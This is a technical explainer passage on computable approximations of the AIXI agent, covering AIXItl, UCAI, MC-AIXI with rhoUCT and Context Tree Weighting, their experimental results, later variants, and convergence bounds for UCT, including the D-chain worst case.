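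Hutter illustrates the theorem with matrix multiplication. The standard method for two *n* × *n* matrices takes about 2*n*³ steps, and a known method's time grows only as *n* to the power 2.81. Suppose an undiscovered method takes *n*² log *n* steps and has a proof of its correctness and speed. On very large matrices, Hutter's algorithm would then take at most about five times as long as that method, without anyone having to discover it. But he adds that even the *n* to the power 2.81 method is slower than the standard one at every practical size, because its constant is so large, and the constants in his own theorem are far larger.

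The requirement for proofs also avoids a conflict with Blum's speed-up theorem, which shows that for some problems, every program can be replaced by a faster one. Hutter's algorithm is compared only with programs that have a proof. It has no such proof itself, because proving it correct within the same formal system would also prove that system consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

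Expectimax for a known, computable model is a well-defined problem, so a programmer could use a slow expectimax planner as the specification. Hutter's algorithm would then search for faster programs that provably choose the same actions. It cannot do this for AIXI, because no program computes AIXI's actions. It is also not an anytime algorithm, because it gives no answer until it has the exact one.

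### A mixture of bounded environments

To get a computable agent, Hutter first tries the obvious change to AIXI, which is to leave long and slow programs out of its mixture. With a maximum length *l* and a maximum running time *t*, the probability of percepts *x*₁ to *x_n* given actions *a*₁ to *a_n* becomes

$$\xi^{t,l}(x_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})=\sum_{\rho:\ \ell(\rho)\le l,\ t(\rho)\le t}2^{-\ell(\rho)}\,\rho(x_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n}).$$

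Each ρ is a program that calculates the probabilities of percepts, ℓ(ρ) is its length and *t*(ρ) is its running time. The agent then plans by expectimax as before. As *t* and *l* grow, the bounded mixture approaches AIXI's.

A larger *t* changes what this agent believes as well as how much it can calculate. In the earlier example, a 3-bit program predicted a red lamp and a 5-bit program predicted a green one, so pressing right first was worth 8.8 points and pressing left first was worth 7. Suppose the green program takes 2,000 steps and *t* is 1,000. The agent is then certain that the lamp will be red, so it values right at 6 and presses left. Once *t* reaches 2,000, the green program enters the mixture and the agent presses right.

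The agent is also very slow. If *A* is the number of actions, *X* the number of percepts and *h* the number of cycles it looks ahead, each decision takes time proportional to

$$(A\,X)^{h}\cdot 2^{l}\cdot t.$$

The first factor is the amount of computation plain expectimax needs, which was already about 10¹⁸ in the earlier 20-cycle example. The agent is competitive with any exhaustive planner that knows the true environment, if the environment is within the limits and the agent gets 2ˡ times as much computing time as the planner. Hutter considers this comparison uninteresting. In chess, an exhaustive planner that has to move in a reasonable time plays very badly, so matching it is not much of an achievement.

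### AIXItl chooses among policies

AIXItl searches over policies instead of environments. Each candidate is a program that reads the history and proposes an action by any method. One candidate might be a chess program with clever shortcuts, and another might always press left. In every cycle, AIXItl runs all the candidates and uses the proposal that looks best. This avoids the exhaustive planning of the bounded mixture, but AIXItl needs a way to tell which proposal is best.

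The ideal measure would be a candidate's expected reward under AIXI's mixture, but no computer can calculate that exactly. Hutter therefore requires each candidate to output a number along with its action. This number, its rating *w*, is an estimate of the reward that AIXI's mixture would predict if the candidate chose all the actions from now on. A careless or badly designed program could print a huge rating for a terrible action, so Hutter admits only programs that never overrate themselves. He calls such a program *p* a valid approximation. In every cycle *k* and after every history *h*, it must satisfy

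$$w_k^{p}(h)\le V_k^{p}(h),$$

where *V* is the program's true expected reward under AIXI's mixture.

The rating may be too low but never too high. This suits AIXI's mixture, because a computer can approach its values from below. AIXItl accepts a candidate only if a proof establishes that it is valid. The agent has three limits: *l* for the length of candidates, *t* for their steps per cycle, and *l_P* for the length of proofs. The algorithm has nine steps:

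1. Write out every binary string of length *l_P* and read each one as a proof in a fixed formal logic. Keep every program that one of these strings proves to be a valid approximation.
2. Discard all programs longer than *l* bits.
3. Allow each remaining program *t* steps per cycle. If it takes longer, stop it, set its rating to 0 and assign it an arbitrary action.
4. Start the first cycle.
5. Run every program on the history so far, continuing from its state in the previous cycle.
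6. Select the program with the highest rating.
7. Take the action it proposes.
8. Receive the next percept.
9. Begin the next cycle and return to step 5.

Suppose that AIXI's mixture again values left at 7 points and right at 8.8 as the first press on the two-button machine. Four programs compete:

| Program | First press | Rating | What AIXItl does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left | 7 | Keeps the rating |
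| B | Right | 6 | Keeps the rating, although it is too low |
| C | Right | 20 | Excludes the program, because no proof can show that it is valid |
| D | Right | 8.5 | Sets the rating to 0, because the program runs out of time |

AIXItl selects program A and presses left, which is the worse action by AIXI's standard. If *t* is large enough for program D to finish, D has the highest rating and AIXItl presses right.

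### What AIXItl's guarantee covers

Hutter calls one program "effectively more or equally intelligent" than another if its rating is at least as high in every cycle and after every history. He proves in Theorem 14 that AIXItl is, in this sense, at least as intelligent as every program that is at most *l* bits long, uses at most *t* steps per cycle, and has a proof of validity no longer than *l_P* bits.

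AIXItl needs an enormous amount of computation. The proof search in step 1 takes time proportional to *l_P*² × 2 to the power *l_P*, although AIXItl does this only once. Each cycle then takes time proportional to 2ˡ × *t*. A 100-bit program is very short, about as much as 12 characters of text, but for *l* = 100, 2ˡ is already about 1.27 × 10³⁰. Even if every program needed only one step, a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would take about 40,000 years to choose one action.

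The setup takes even more steps, because a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program. With *l_P* = 200, the formula gives about 6 × 10⁶⁴ steps.

AIXItl's own code is short, because its length grows only with the logarithm of *l* × *t* × *l_P*. The code could easily fit within *l* bits, but AIXItl takes far more than *t* steps per cycle, so it can never be one of its own candidates.

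Theorem 14 compares programs' ratings, not their rewards. In the table, program A has a higher rating, but program B proposes a better action. Hutter acknowledges that a program might choose good actions quickly but take unreasonably long to justify them. He doubts that a sophisticated program could choose well without some kind of justification, but concedes that the justification may be hard to turn into a provable estimate of reward. A valid program may also have only a very long proof of its validity, or none.

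AIXItl's expected score can be lower than the selected program's rating, because a different program may be selected in the next cycle. Suppose program D is selected for the first press and finishes within the time limit. It presses right with a rating of 8.5, which is valid because D would eventually compute the correct second press. But if D needs more than *t* steps for the second press, AIXItl sets its rating to 0 and may follow another program that presses the wrong button. AIXItl's expected score can then be less than 8.5 points, although D's rating was valid.

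Hutter raises the related problem that a program may have to continue a strategy that another program began. He compares this to taking over someone else's chess game halfway through. He expects less trouble when the agent's life consists of separate episodes, since a better program can take over between them.

All the ratings also refer to AIXI's mixture, so even a valid one can lead to a poor result if the mixture is misleading.

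### How AIXItl approaches AIXI

Let *V** be the highest expected reward that any policy can achieve under AIXI's mixture after a given history. Hutter considers a series of programs *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃, ..., where *pᵢ* spends *i* steps approximating *V** from below, then outputs its estimate as a rating, along with the corresponding action. The rating approaches *V** as *i* grows, and Hutter argues that such programs can be proved valid.

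Once *l*, *t* and *l_P* are large enough, *pᵢ* is one of AIXItl's candidates. The program *s* that AIXItl selects must have a rating at least as high, so

$$w(p_i)\le w(s)\le V(s)\le V^{*}.$$

As *i* grows, the left end of this chain approaches *V**, so everything in between must approach it too. The selected program's expected reward therefore approaches AIXI's, and so does the value of its next action, assuming that AIXI chooses all later actions.

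All three limits have to grow. If *l_P* stays fixed, step 1 finds the same finite set of programs however large *t* becomes, and the best of them may fall well short of *V**.

The convergence isn't uniform over cycles. For any given cycle and history, some setting of the three limits brings AIXItl within ε of AIXI's value, but no single setting is guaranteed to work for every cycle. For example, if a good estimate in cycle *k* takes *k*² steps, then *t* = 10,000 gives AIXItl enough time up to cycle 100 but too little afterwards.

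Hutter says this lack of uniformity doesn't matter, because AIXItl can select a different program in each cycle. That is enough for convergence in any one cycle. But an agent with fixed limits has a finite list of candidate programs, and the list may not contain a good one for cycle one million.

A finite lifetime removes the difficulty. If the agent lives for *m* cycles and has finitely many possible actions and percepts, it has finitely many possible histories, so some setting of the limits works for all of them. The agent then loses at most ε in expected reward per action, and at most *m* × ε over its lifetime. But no general method can calculate that setting in advance, for the same reason that AIXI's approximations have no usable stopping time.

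Hutter became more cautious about this limit. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (2000), he stated that AIXItl converges to AIXI's behaviour as *t* and *l* grow. In the 2003 report, he says only that he expects this "in some sense", and he includes *l_P* among the limits that must grow. The caution seems justified because the argument above is about value, and when two actions have equal value, AIXItl may keep choosing a different one from AIXI.

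Encryption shows how far AIXItl can be from AIXI at practical limits. Hutter considers an agent that has to decrypt a message using only the public key, which is the product of two large prime numbers. This is easy for AIXI, because a very short program can find the prime factors by trial and error, and AIXI ignores how long that takes. AIXItl could also find the factors during its setup and then decrypt the message easily, but Hutter points out that no practical setup time would be long enough.

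### UCAI: making the environments terminate

Katayama (2019), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, makes AIXI computable without limiting the length of its programs. His agent, Unlimited Computable AI (UCAI), keeps AIXI's expectimax over a weighted mixture of environments, but it writes the environments in a language where every program finishes. Some typed lambda calculi, a family of simple programming languages, have this property. The agent therefore never waits forever for a percept.

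There are still infinitely many programs, but the long ones carry little weight, so the agent can calculate how much they could change its estimates. Suppose every possible total lies between 0 and 20 points. The agent has run programs with 90% of the weight, and their average total is 9 for right and 7 for left. The true value of right is then at least 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and at most 8.1 + 0.1 × 20 = 10.1. The range for left is 6.3 to 8.3, which overlaps with the range for right, so the agent can't yet be sure which is better. If the averages are the same once it has run 95% of the weight, the ranges become 8.55 to 9.55 for right and 6.65 to 7.65 for left, and right is certain to be better.

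This is stronger than limit computability, because each estimate comes with a bound on its error. Katayama achieves this with exact real arithmetic, techniques that compute a number one digit at a time and never revise a digit. They use the digits −1, 0 and 1, so that a later −1 can make up for an earlier digit that was slightly too high. At a deadline, the agent can choose among the actions that look best on the digits it has so far.

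Exact ties would still make the comparison run forever. Katayama avoids them by reducing each program's weight by a tiny random fraction (he suggests at most 2⁻⁶⁴). Two actions then have exactly the same value with probability 0, so UCAI finds the single best action in finite time with probability 1. But that time has no fixed limit. Actions that would have tied under the original weights now differ very slightly in value, and the agent may have to run a vast number of programs to tell them apart.

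Katayama calls UCAI more powerful than AIXItl because its language can express any program with a time limit and because it sets no maximum program length. But he describes AIXItl as an agent that limits its environment programs, which fits Hutter's bounded mixture better than the agent that selects among policies. We can therefore learn little from his comparison about the policy-selecting agent.

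UCAI also converges on a different ideal from AIXI's, since its mixture leaves out every environment that its language can't express. Katayama argues that this loses little, because a physical environment can run any computation over many cycles and doesn't need to complete an unlimited computation within one. His argument defends the range of environments the agent can represent, but doesn't address the computation that planning requires. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) concludes that UCAI has the same problem with computation time as AIXItl.

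## How do Monte Carlo planners approximate AIXI?

AIXItl and UCAI are computable but far too slow to use. In 2010, Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI, an agent that ran on an ordinary workstation but no longer converged on AIXI itself. ("MC" stands for Monte Carlo, a class of methods that estimate a quantity by random sampling.) MC-AIXI reduces computation by replacing AIXI's expectimax planning with ρUCT and its mixture of environments with Context Tree Weighting, a fast way to average the predictions of a huge number of small models.

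### How ρUCT spends its simulations

ρUCT extends UCT, a search method that Kocsis and Szepesvári published in 2006 and that soon proved itself in programs for the board game Go. UCT plans from the current state of the world. ρUCT plans from the agent's whole history, so it also works when the latest observation leaves out something important.

The planner keeps a tree of possible futures in memory. At a decision node the agent chooses an action, and at a chance node the model supplies a percept. The two kinds of node alternate, like the maxima and averages in the expectimax formula. Each node stores its number of visits and its average return. Every simulation has four phases:

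1. Selection: the planner moves down the existing tree, choosing actions with the formula below.
2. Expansion: when it leaves the tree, it adds a new node.
3. Simulation: it continues to the horizon with a simple rule called the rollout policy, which picks actions at random by default.
4. Backup: it updates the averages and visit counts along the path.

During selection, the planner takes the action *a* with the highest value of

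$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}.$$

The first term is the action's average return so far, divided by the largest possible range of the return (*m* remaining cycles, with rewards between α and β). The second term is a bonus for actions the planner has rarely tried, where *T*(*h*) is the number of visits to the node and *T*(*ha*) is the number of times the planner took action *a* there. The planner chooses actions it has never tried before any others.

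Suppose the planner has run ten simulations of the two-button machine, where *m* is 2 and rewards lie between 0 and 20. It has tried left seven times, averaging 7 points, and right three times, averaging an unlucky 2. If *C* is 1, left scores 0.175 + 0.574 = 0.749 and right scores 0.05 + 0.876 = 0.926, so the planner tries right again. If *C* is 0.1, left scores 0.232 and right scores 0.138, so the planner stays with left and won't return to right until it has run more than 300 simulations. A low *C* therefore produces a deep tree that follows a few promising actions, while a high *C* produces a shallow, bushy one.

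The planner converges on the correct first press because it builds a tree. If the second press is random, pressing right first averages only 6.5 points, half a point less than pressing left. A planner that tried each first press many times but always continued at random would therefore choose left, however long it ran. ρUCT adds nodes for the green and red lamps and learns the better second press at each, which raises its estimate for pressing right to 13 points.

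It also saves a lot of computation by adding a percept to the tree only after a simulation has produced it. In Veness and colleagues' encoding, noughts and crosses has 19,683 possible observations, and exact expectimax would need a branch for each one after every action.

The convergence theorem states that, for every ε > 0 and every history *h*,

$$\lim_{T(h)\to\infty}\Pr\left(|V(h)-\hat V(h)|\le\varepsilon\right)=1.$$

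Here *V* is the exact expectimax value for the given model and horizon. The theorem doesn't specify how many simulations are enough.

### Context Tree Weighting

MC-AIXI encodes actions, observations and rewards as bits, so it can learn a model by learning to predict the next bit. A prediction suffix tree bases each prediction on the most recent bits. One of Veness and colleagues' examples has three leaves, each giving a probability that the next bit is 1. If the last bit was 1, the tree uses the first leaf. If the last bit was 0, the bit before it determines which of the other two leaves the tree uses. After the bits 1110, for instance, the tree predicts a 1 with probability 0.3.

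After *a* zeros and *b* ones, a leaf estimates the probability that the next bit is 1 as (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1). This estimate is ½ with no data and ⅞ after three ones and no zeros.

Nobody knows beforehand how much history a tree needs to include, so Context Tree Weighting averages over all trees up to a maximum depth *D*. It gives each tree a weight of 2^(−*L*), where *L* is the length in bits of a code that describes the tree's shape. With *D* = 3, the three-leaf tree has the code 10100 and a weight of 1/32. This weighting favours small trees, in place of AIXI's bias toward short programs.

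There are 26 trees of depth at most 3, 677 of depth at most 4 and 458,330 of depth at most 5, and MC-AIXI used depths from 32 to 96. No computer could go through them one by one. Context Tree Weighting gets the exact average by storing one number at each node *n* of a single large tree:

$$P_w(n)=\tfrac12\,P_{KT}(n)+\tfrac12\,P_w(n0)\,P_w(n1).$$

*P_KT*(*n*) is the probability of the bits seen in the node's context, estimated from the node's own counts. The nodes *n*0 and *n*1 extend that context one bit further back. The formula gives half the weight to this node's own estimate and half to the estimate from the longer contexts. Nodes at the maximum depth *D* use only their own counts. A new bit changes only the nodes on one path, so the work per bit grows in proportion to *D*.

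For example, let *D* be 1, and suppose that after an initial 0 the agent sees the bits 1, 0, 1, 0. A tree that ignores earlier bits gives these four bits a probability of 3/128. A tree that uses the previous bit gives them 9/64, six times as much, because a 1 always follows a 0 here and a 0 always follows a 1. Both trees started with a weight of ½, so the second now has 6/7 of the total. The first tree gives a probability of ½ that the next bit is 1, and the second gives 5/6, so the weighted average is about 79%.

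*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010), a shorter account of the same project, uses one context tree for all the bits. The full version uses a separate tree for each bit of a percept, so the model can distinguish observation bits from reward bits. The time per prediction doesn't grow as the agent runs longer.

The model also learns from each simulated percept as if it were real, and reverses these updates after the simulation. ρUCT can therefore assign value to an action for the information it provides, as long as that information leads to more reward before the horizon.

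### What MC-AIXI converges on

If *D* and *m* stay fixed while the number of simulations grows, MC-AIXI's estimates converge to the expectimax values for an *m*-cycle horizon under the mixture of suffix trees. This limit is very different from AIXI. In the experiments, *m* ranged from 2 to 12 cycles. The largest test, a version of the video game Pacman, used 26 bits per cycle, so a depth of *D* = 96 covered less than four cycles of history.

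The restricted mixture limits the agent even with unlimited computation. Suppose the lamp's colour on the two-button machine followed the binary digits of π. A short program prints those digits, so AIXI would soon predict every colour. As far as anyone knows, a short run of the digits gives no clue to the next one, so a suffix tree of limited depth would do no better than guessing.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal on average over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity, but not in each one. Replacing this weighted mixture of environments therefore changes which action counts as best, as well as how accurately the agent finds it.

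Veness and colleagues also prove two results about learning. Both require an environment that is stationary, meaning that its rules never change, and *n*-Markov, meaning that the next percept depends only on the last *n* cycles and the current action. First, if the trees are deep enough, the average squared error in the model's estimate of any fixed policy's value falls in proportion to log *b*/*b*, where *b* is the number of cycles in the agent's lifetime. Second, the average reward of an agent that plans with a suitable mixture approaches the best possible as its lifetime grows. This result also requires an ergodic environment, which roughly means that no mistake is permanent.

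They combine the second result with ρUCT's convergence to argue that MC-AIXI approaches the best average reward in such environments, but they say this argument "isn't completely rigorous". The theorem covers only a mixture whose members can be put in a numbered list, and the counting rule at the leaves makes their mixture too large to list. They suggest replacing each leaf's counts with a fine grid of fixed probabilities, which would behave almost identically.

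The planning horizon seems a more serious gap, because the agent in the theorem always plans to the end of its life, while MC-AIXI plans a few cycles ahead. So even a rigorous version of the argument would apply to an agent that nobody could run.

### Why MC-AIXI needs random actions

AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration because it plans over its whole remaining life. It tries an unfamiliar action whenever it expects the information to bring more reward later than the action gives up now. MC-AIXI counts only benefits that arrive within its short horizon. The agent that planned to the end of each round on the two-button machine had the same limitation, so it pressed left forever.

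Veness and colleagues therefore made MC-AIXI sometimes take a random action instead of the one its planner selects. In cycle *t* of the learning phase, it does this with probability εγᵗ. For a problem called Tiger, they set ε to 0.99 and γ to 0.9999, so about 99% of actions are random at first, 36% after 10,000 cycles and 8% after 25,000.

More simulations wouldn't remove these actions, because their frequency depends only on the agent's age. The convergence theorem applies to the actions the planner selects, but the learning agent sometimes takes random ones instead. Random actions can also lose a lot of reward. In Tiger, the agent chooses between two doors, one hiding a pot of gold worth 10 points and the other a tiger that carries a 100-point penalty. Opening a door at random loses 45 points on average. In an environment where mistakes are permanent, a single random action could ruin the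 agent's future rewards.

### What the experiments measured

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small problems and Pacman. The agent started without a model of any of them and first learned with random exploration. They then switched exploration off and measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles. Their computer had two quad-core 2.53 GHz processors.

The table below shows the resources that gave optimal or nearly optimal play on the small problems. The last column is for a simpler planner with the same learned model and number of simulations. It tries each first action many times, chooses later actions at random and never builds a tree.

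| Problem | Cycles of learning | Simulations per decision | Seconds per decision | Reward per cycle, ρUCT | Reward per cycle, one-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d-maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese Maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4×4 Grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
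| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The simpler planner did about as well on most of the problems, and Tiger shows why. The agent can open a door or listen. Listening costs 1 point and locates the tiger correctly 85% of the time. After two matching reports, the agent is about 97% sure where the tiger is, and opening the other door is worth about 6.7 points. A planner that compares only the next action can compute this. Listening until one door is two reports ahead earns about 1.08 points per cycle, close to what both planners scored.

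In Extended Tiger, the agent starts in a chair. It can learn about the tiger only while sitting, and must stand up before it can open a door. Finding the gold now earns 30 points. Even when the agent knows where the tiger is, the simpler planner evaluates standing up as if the agent will act at random afterwards, and opening a random door has an expected value of −35 points. The agent therefore stays in the chair. Its score of −0.97 is close to the −1 it would get by listening in every cycle, so it probably listened most of the time. ρUCT's tree lets it plan to open the correct door after standing up, and it scored 3.97.

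Veness and colleagues attribute the large number of simulations in the two Tiger problems to the planning they involve. But in the original Tiger, the one-step planner did well with the same 25,000 simulations, so planning depth can't be the whole explanation. Noise is probably another part. The total from four random actions after the first has a standard deviation of about 100 points, while opening the right door is only about 8 points better than listening again. With 500 simulations divided among three actions, each average would typically be wrong by about 8 points. With 25,000, the error falls to about 1 point.

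MC-AIXI matched or beat two earlier learning agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on all the small problems where the three could be compared. Active-LZ has a cleaner guarantee than MC-AIXI, since it provably becomes optimal in every *n*-Markov environment, but it learned much more slowly. U-Tree has no such guarantee but performed well on most of the problems. On these tests, the strength of an agent's theoretical guarantee predicted poorly how well it performed after limited experience.

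Pacman was much harder, with about 10⁶⁰ underlying states. The agent had to collect food in a 17 × 17 maze with four ghosts, but it saw only the walls around it and a few clues about nearby food and ghosts. Its performance improved with more learning and with more simulations per decision. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long, empty corridors. Nobody knows the best policy for this game, so we can't tell how close the agent came to it.

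Veness and colleagues expected the agent to do badly wherever suffix trees need too much data, and gave images and audio as examples.

### The rollout policy

ρUCT's rollout policy matters when time is short but not in the limit. With enough simulations, the search tree covers every future up to the horizon, and ρUCT stops using the policy.

On the two-button machine, a planner with random rollouts recommends the right button only one time in four after simulating each first press once. With a rollout policy that always makes the correct second press, this rises to one in two.

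In a preliminary test on Cheese Maze, Veness and colleagues improved performance significantly by training a second context tree to predict the actions that ρUCT chose and using its predictions in place of random rollouts.

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) compared random and learned rollouts on five of the problems, with 500 simulations per decision and 10,000 cycles of experience. Learned rollouts raised the average reward from −1.0 to 1.08 in Cheese Maze, from −0.29 to 0.5 in Tiger and from 0 to 0.24 in the 4×4 Grid. They made no significant difference in rock-paper-scissors and Kuhn poker.

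This was a small experiment, with one run per problem, and the rollout policy may not explain the whole difference. In Cheese Maze, the original agent had scored 1.28 with random rollouts and the same 500 simulations, after only 2,500 cycles of learning. It had taken about 2,200 random actions by then, whereas an agent following Catt and colleagues' exploration schedule takes only about 200 in the entire run. The learned rollouts may have compensated for limited exploration as well as limited computation.

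### Later approximations

Practical AIXI-style agents still combine a Bayesian mixture with tree search or another reinforcement learning method, according to *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Later work has tried to improve both parts.

Catt and colleagues removed the search in a theoretical agent called Self-AIXI. It keeps AIXI's mixture over environments and adds a mixture over policies, which it uses to predict its own behaviour. After each action, it gives more weight to the policies that predicted that action. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that all later actions will follow the policy mixture. By this estimate, its choice is at least as good as the mixture's average choice. The mixture then learns to predict the better choice, which improves the next estimate.

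Catt and colleagues prove that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's value and AIXI's goes to zero as experience grows. The result does not concern increasing compute, and Self-AIXI is as uncomputable as AIXI. The proof assumes that the policy class contains Self-AIXI's own policy, and that the actions Self-AIXI avoids don't lead to much larger losses than the ones it takes.

The second assumption excludes a trap that the two-button machine illustrates. Suppose the machine resets after each round and the agent expects to press at random after pressing right. The agent values right at 6.5 and left at 7, so it presses left. It then never sees itself make a good second press after right, and may never correct its expectation. Catt and colleagues conjecture that their assumption holds except in unusual cases. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), which adds an optional regularisation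 term to Self-AIXI's objective, notes that the agent must still explore enough to gather accurate data about the world.

*A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) keeps ρUCT but changes the model. Each node in its context trees can test any yes-or-no property of the history, such as whether the observed infection rate has passed a certain level, rather than only the most recent bits. This lets a programmer supply background knowledge, and the agent selects the properties that best predict rewards.

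Yang-Zhao and colleagues tested the agent on a simulated epidemic in a network of 1,133 people and gave it 1,489 questions to choose from. In each cycle it could do nothing, vaccinate a group or quarantine a group. It did better than two older methods given the same questions. It relied on quarantine when vaccines were weak and mostly vaccinated when they were strong. But the researchers acknowledge that its behaviour was mostly not optimal. For example, it kept vaccinating people who were already fully protected, partly because none of the available questions tested for that alone.

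*Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) addresses this kind of gap by letting a human or another outside source supply knowledge while the agent runs. The agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, turns this knowledge into additional candidate models. Its convergence guarantee is relative to the value of the best available sequence of models, so its limit depends on what the outside source provides.

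## How fast do planners converge, and can they tell how close they are?

The convergence theorem for ρUCT guarantees that the planner eventually settles on the best action, but it doesn't specify how many simulations that takes. Some other planners have stronger guarantees. We can compare planners by their simple regret, which is the value an agent loses by taking the action the planner recommends when it stops instead of the best one, assuming that the agent acts optimally afterwards. On the two-button machine, recommending left has a simple regret of 13 − 7 = 6 points, and recommending right has none.

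Let *r_n* be the simple regret after *n* units of computation. Guarantees come in three grades, from weakest to strongest:

- **Bare convergence:** *r_n* → 0 as *n* → ∞.
- **A known rate:** *r_n* ≤ *f*(*n*), at least on average, for some explicit formula *f* that falls to zero.
- **A certificate:** when the planner stops, it also outputs a number *u_n* such that *r_n* ≤ *u_n*.

A guarantee of convergence alone does not bound the error at any particular *n*. A user who knows the rate and the constants in *f* can calculate a sufficient budget beforehand. A certificate requires no such knowledge, because the planner computes it from its search results on the current problem. The anytime algorithm for ε-optimal AIXI is guaranteed only to converge, while Katayama's UCAI bounds its error at every stage.

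### What the theorem about UCT guarantees

Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, wanted a planner that would rarely err if stopped early and would find the best action if run long enough. Their main theorem applies to their planner, UCT, on finite-horizon problems with a suitable exploration bonus. The bias in UCT's estimate of the best value shrinks in proportion to log *n*/*n*, where *n* is the number of simulations, and the probability of recommending a wrong action goes to zero at a polynomial rate.

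This looks like a known rate, but the formula behind it is

$$\Pr(\text{wrong action})\le C\,n^{-\frac{\rho}{2}\left(\frac{\Delta}{36}\right)^2}.$$

Δ is the gap in value between the best and second-best actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. *C* and ρ are positive constants of unspecified size. If Δ is 0.1 and ρ is 1, the exponent is −1/259,200, so halving the bound takes 2²⁵⁹²⁰⁰ times as many simulations, and for practical purposes the bound guarantees only that the planner eventually converges.

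Kocsis and Szepesvári omitted most of the details of their proof for lack of space, and Shah (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, called the argument incomplete for UCT's logarithmic bonus. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) explains that the original analysis relies on independence assumptions that don't hold in a search tree, where each simulation's path depends on earlier results. Shah proved the missing property in deterministic environments for a bonus that grows as a power of the number of visits. The 2026 paper mentions an extension to random environments and cites a related 2025 analysis by Cömer and colleagues.

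UCT seems to converge eventually. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, point out that the bonus for a neglected branch keeps growing, so UCT returns to every branch infinitely often. But they also found a search problem where UCT takes an extraordinarily long time to try the best path even once.

### A corridor where UCT gets stuck

Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, call this problem the *D*-chain. It is like a corridor of *D* steps where the agent can leave or continue at each step. Leaving at once gives a reward of 1 − 1/*D*, leaving after one step gives 1 − 2/*D*, and so on down to 0 at the last exit. Walking to the end gives 1. With ten steps, for example, the exits give rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.

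Until UCT reaches the end, everything it finds suggests that walking further is a mistake. It continues only because of its exploration bonus. Consider the first simulation that reaches the end, and let *m_d* be the number of earlier simulations that walked at least *d* steps. At every point, this simulation chose to continue even though continuing had an average at least 1/*D* lower than leaving. The bonus for continuing must have made up the difference, so

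$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m_{d-1}}{m_d}}\ge\frac1D,\qquad\text{which means}\qquad m_{d-1}\ge e^{\,m_d/(2D^2)}.$$

The bonus for continuing must also have been larger than the bonus for leaving, so UCT had continued no more often than it had left. This gives a second condition, *m*_{d−1} ≥ 2*m_d*.

We can count backwards from the end of the corridor, starting with one simulation at the last exit. At first the doubling condition gives the larger bound, so the counts are at least 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Once the count is far enough above 2*D*², the exponential condition gives the larger bound. For *D* = 16, 2*D*² is 512, and doubling gives at least 8,192 simulations that walked two steps. At least *e* to the power of 8,192/512, or about 8.9 million, must then have walked one step. The total must be at least *e* to the power of 8.9 million/512, which is more than 10⁷⁵⁰⁰.

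| Steps in the corridor | Minimum simulations before UCT reaches the end | Paths in a full binary tree of the same depth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 | 1,024 |
| 14 | 34,000 | 16,384 |
| 15 | 450 million | 32,768 |
| 16 | 10⁷'⁵⁰⁰ | 65,536 |

In general, the minimum is a tower of exponentials whose height is roughly proportional to *D*. Coquelin and Munos claimed a bound of this kind in 2007, and Orseau and Munos later corrected an error in the proof for rewards between 0 and 1.

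A larger bonus only delays the problem. Multiplying it by 10 replaces 2*D*² with 200*D*², and the minimum then exceeds 10³⁰⁰ at 24 steps. Coquelin and Munos also tried replacing the logarithm with a square root. This reduces the tower to a double exponential, but the minimum is still 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, at 32 steps. Orseau and Munos derive a similar bound for the search in the game-playing program AlphaZero, assuming that its neural network gives both actions equal weight. With a typical exploration constant, their formula gives at least 2²⁵⁶ simulations, or about 10⁷⁷, at 20 steps. (The examples printed in their paper are larger because they use natural logarithms where the formulas have base 2.)

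The loss in the corridor is small, so these numbers are less alarming than they look. Leaving at once gives up only 1/*D*, or about 6% of the best reward at 16 steps. But a small change to the corridor makes the loss much larger. If the reward at every exit is halved and the reward at the end stays at 1, the same argument gives a minimum of more than 10⁵¹ simulations at 18 steps. Before reaching that minimum, UCT recommends an action with a reward of 0.47 when a reward of 1 is available.

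The proof also assumes that the planner tries the exit first at each new point and keeps revisiting paths whose outcome it already knows. Orseau and Munos acknowledge that a planner could avoid these repeat visits in a deterministic problem, and suggest using an infinite tree to prevent that. Random rollouts might also find the end by luck, although a rollout from the entrance of a 16-step corridor has only a 1 in 65,536 chance of doing so.

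Typical problems seem to be much easier. When Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT on random game trees with branching factor *B* and depth *D*, the number of simulations it needed to find the correct move grew roughly as *B* to the power *D*/2. This is about as good as alpha-beta, the standard exact method for such games. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) objects that worst-case results don't explain UCT's success at Go with a limited number of simulations. That is fair, but it also means that the convergence theorem doesn't explain this success either.

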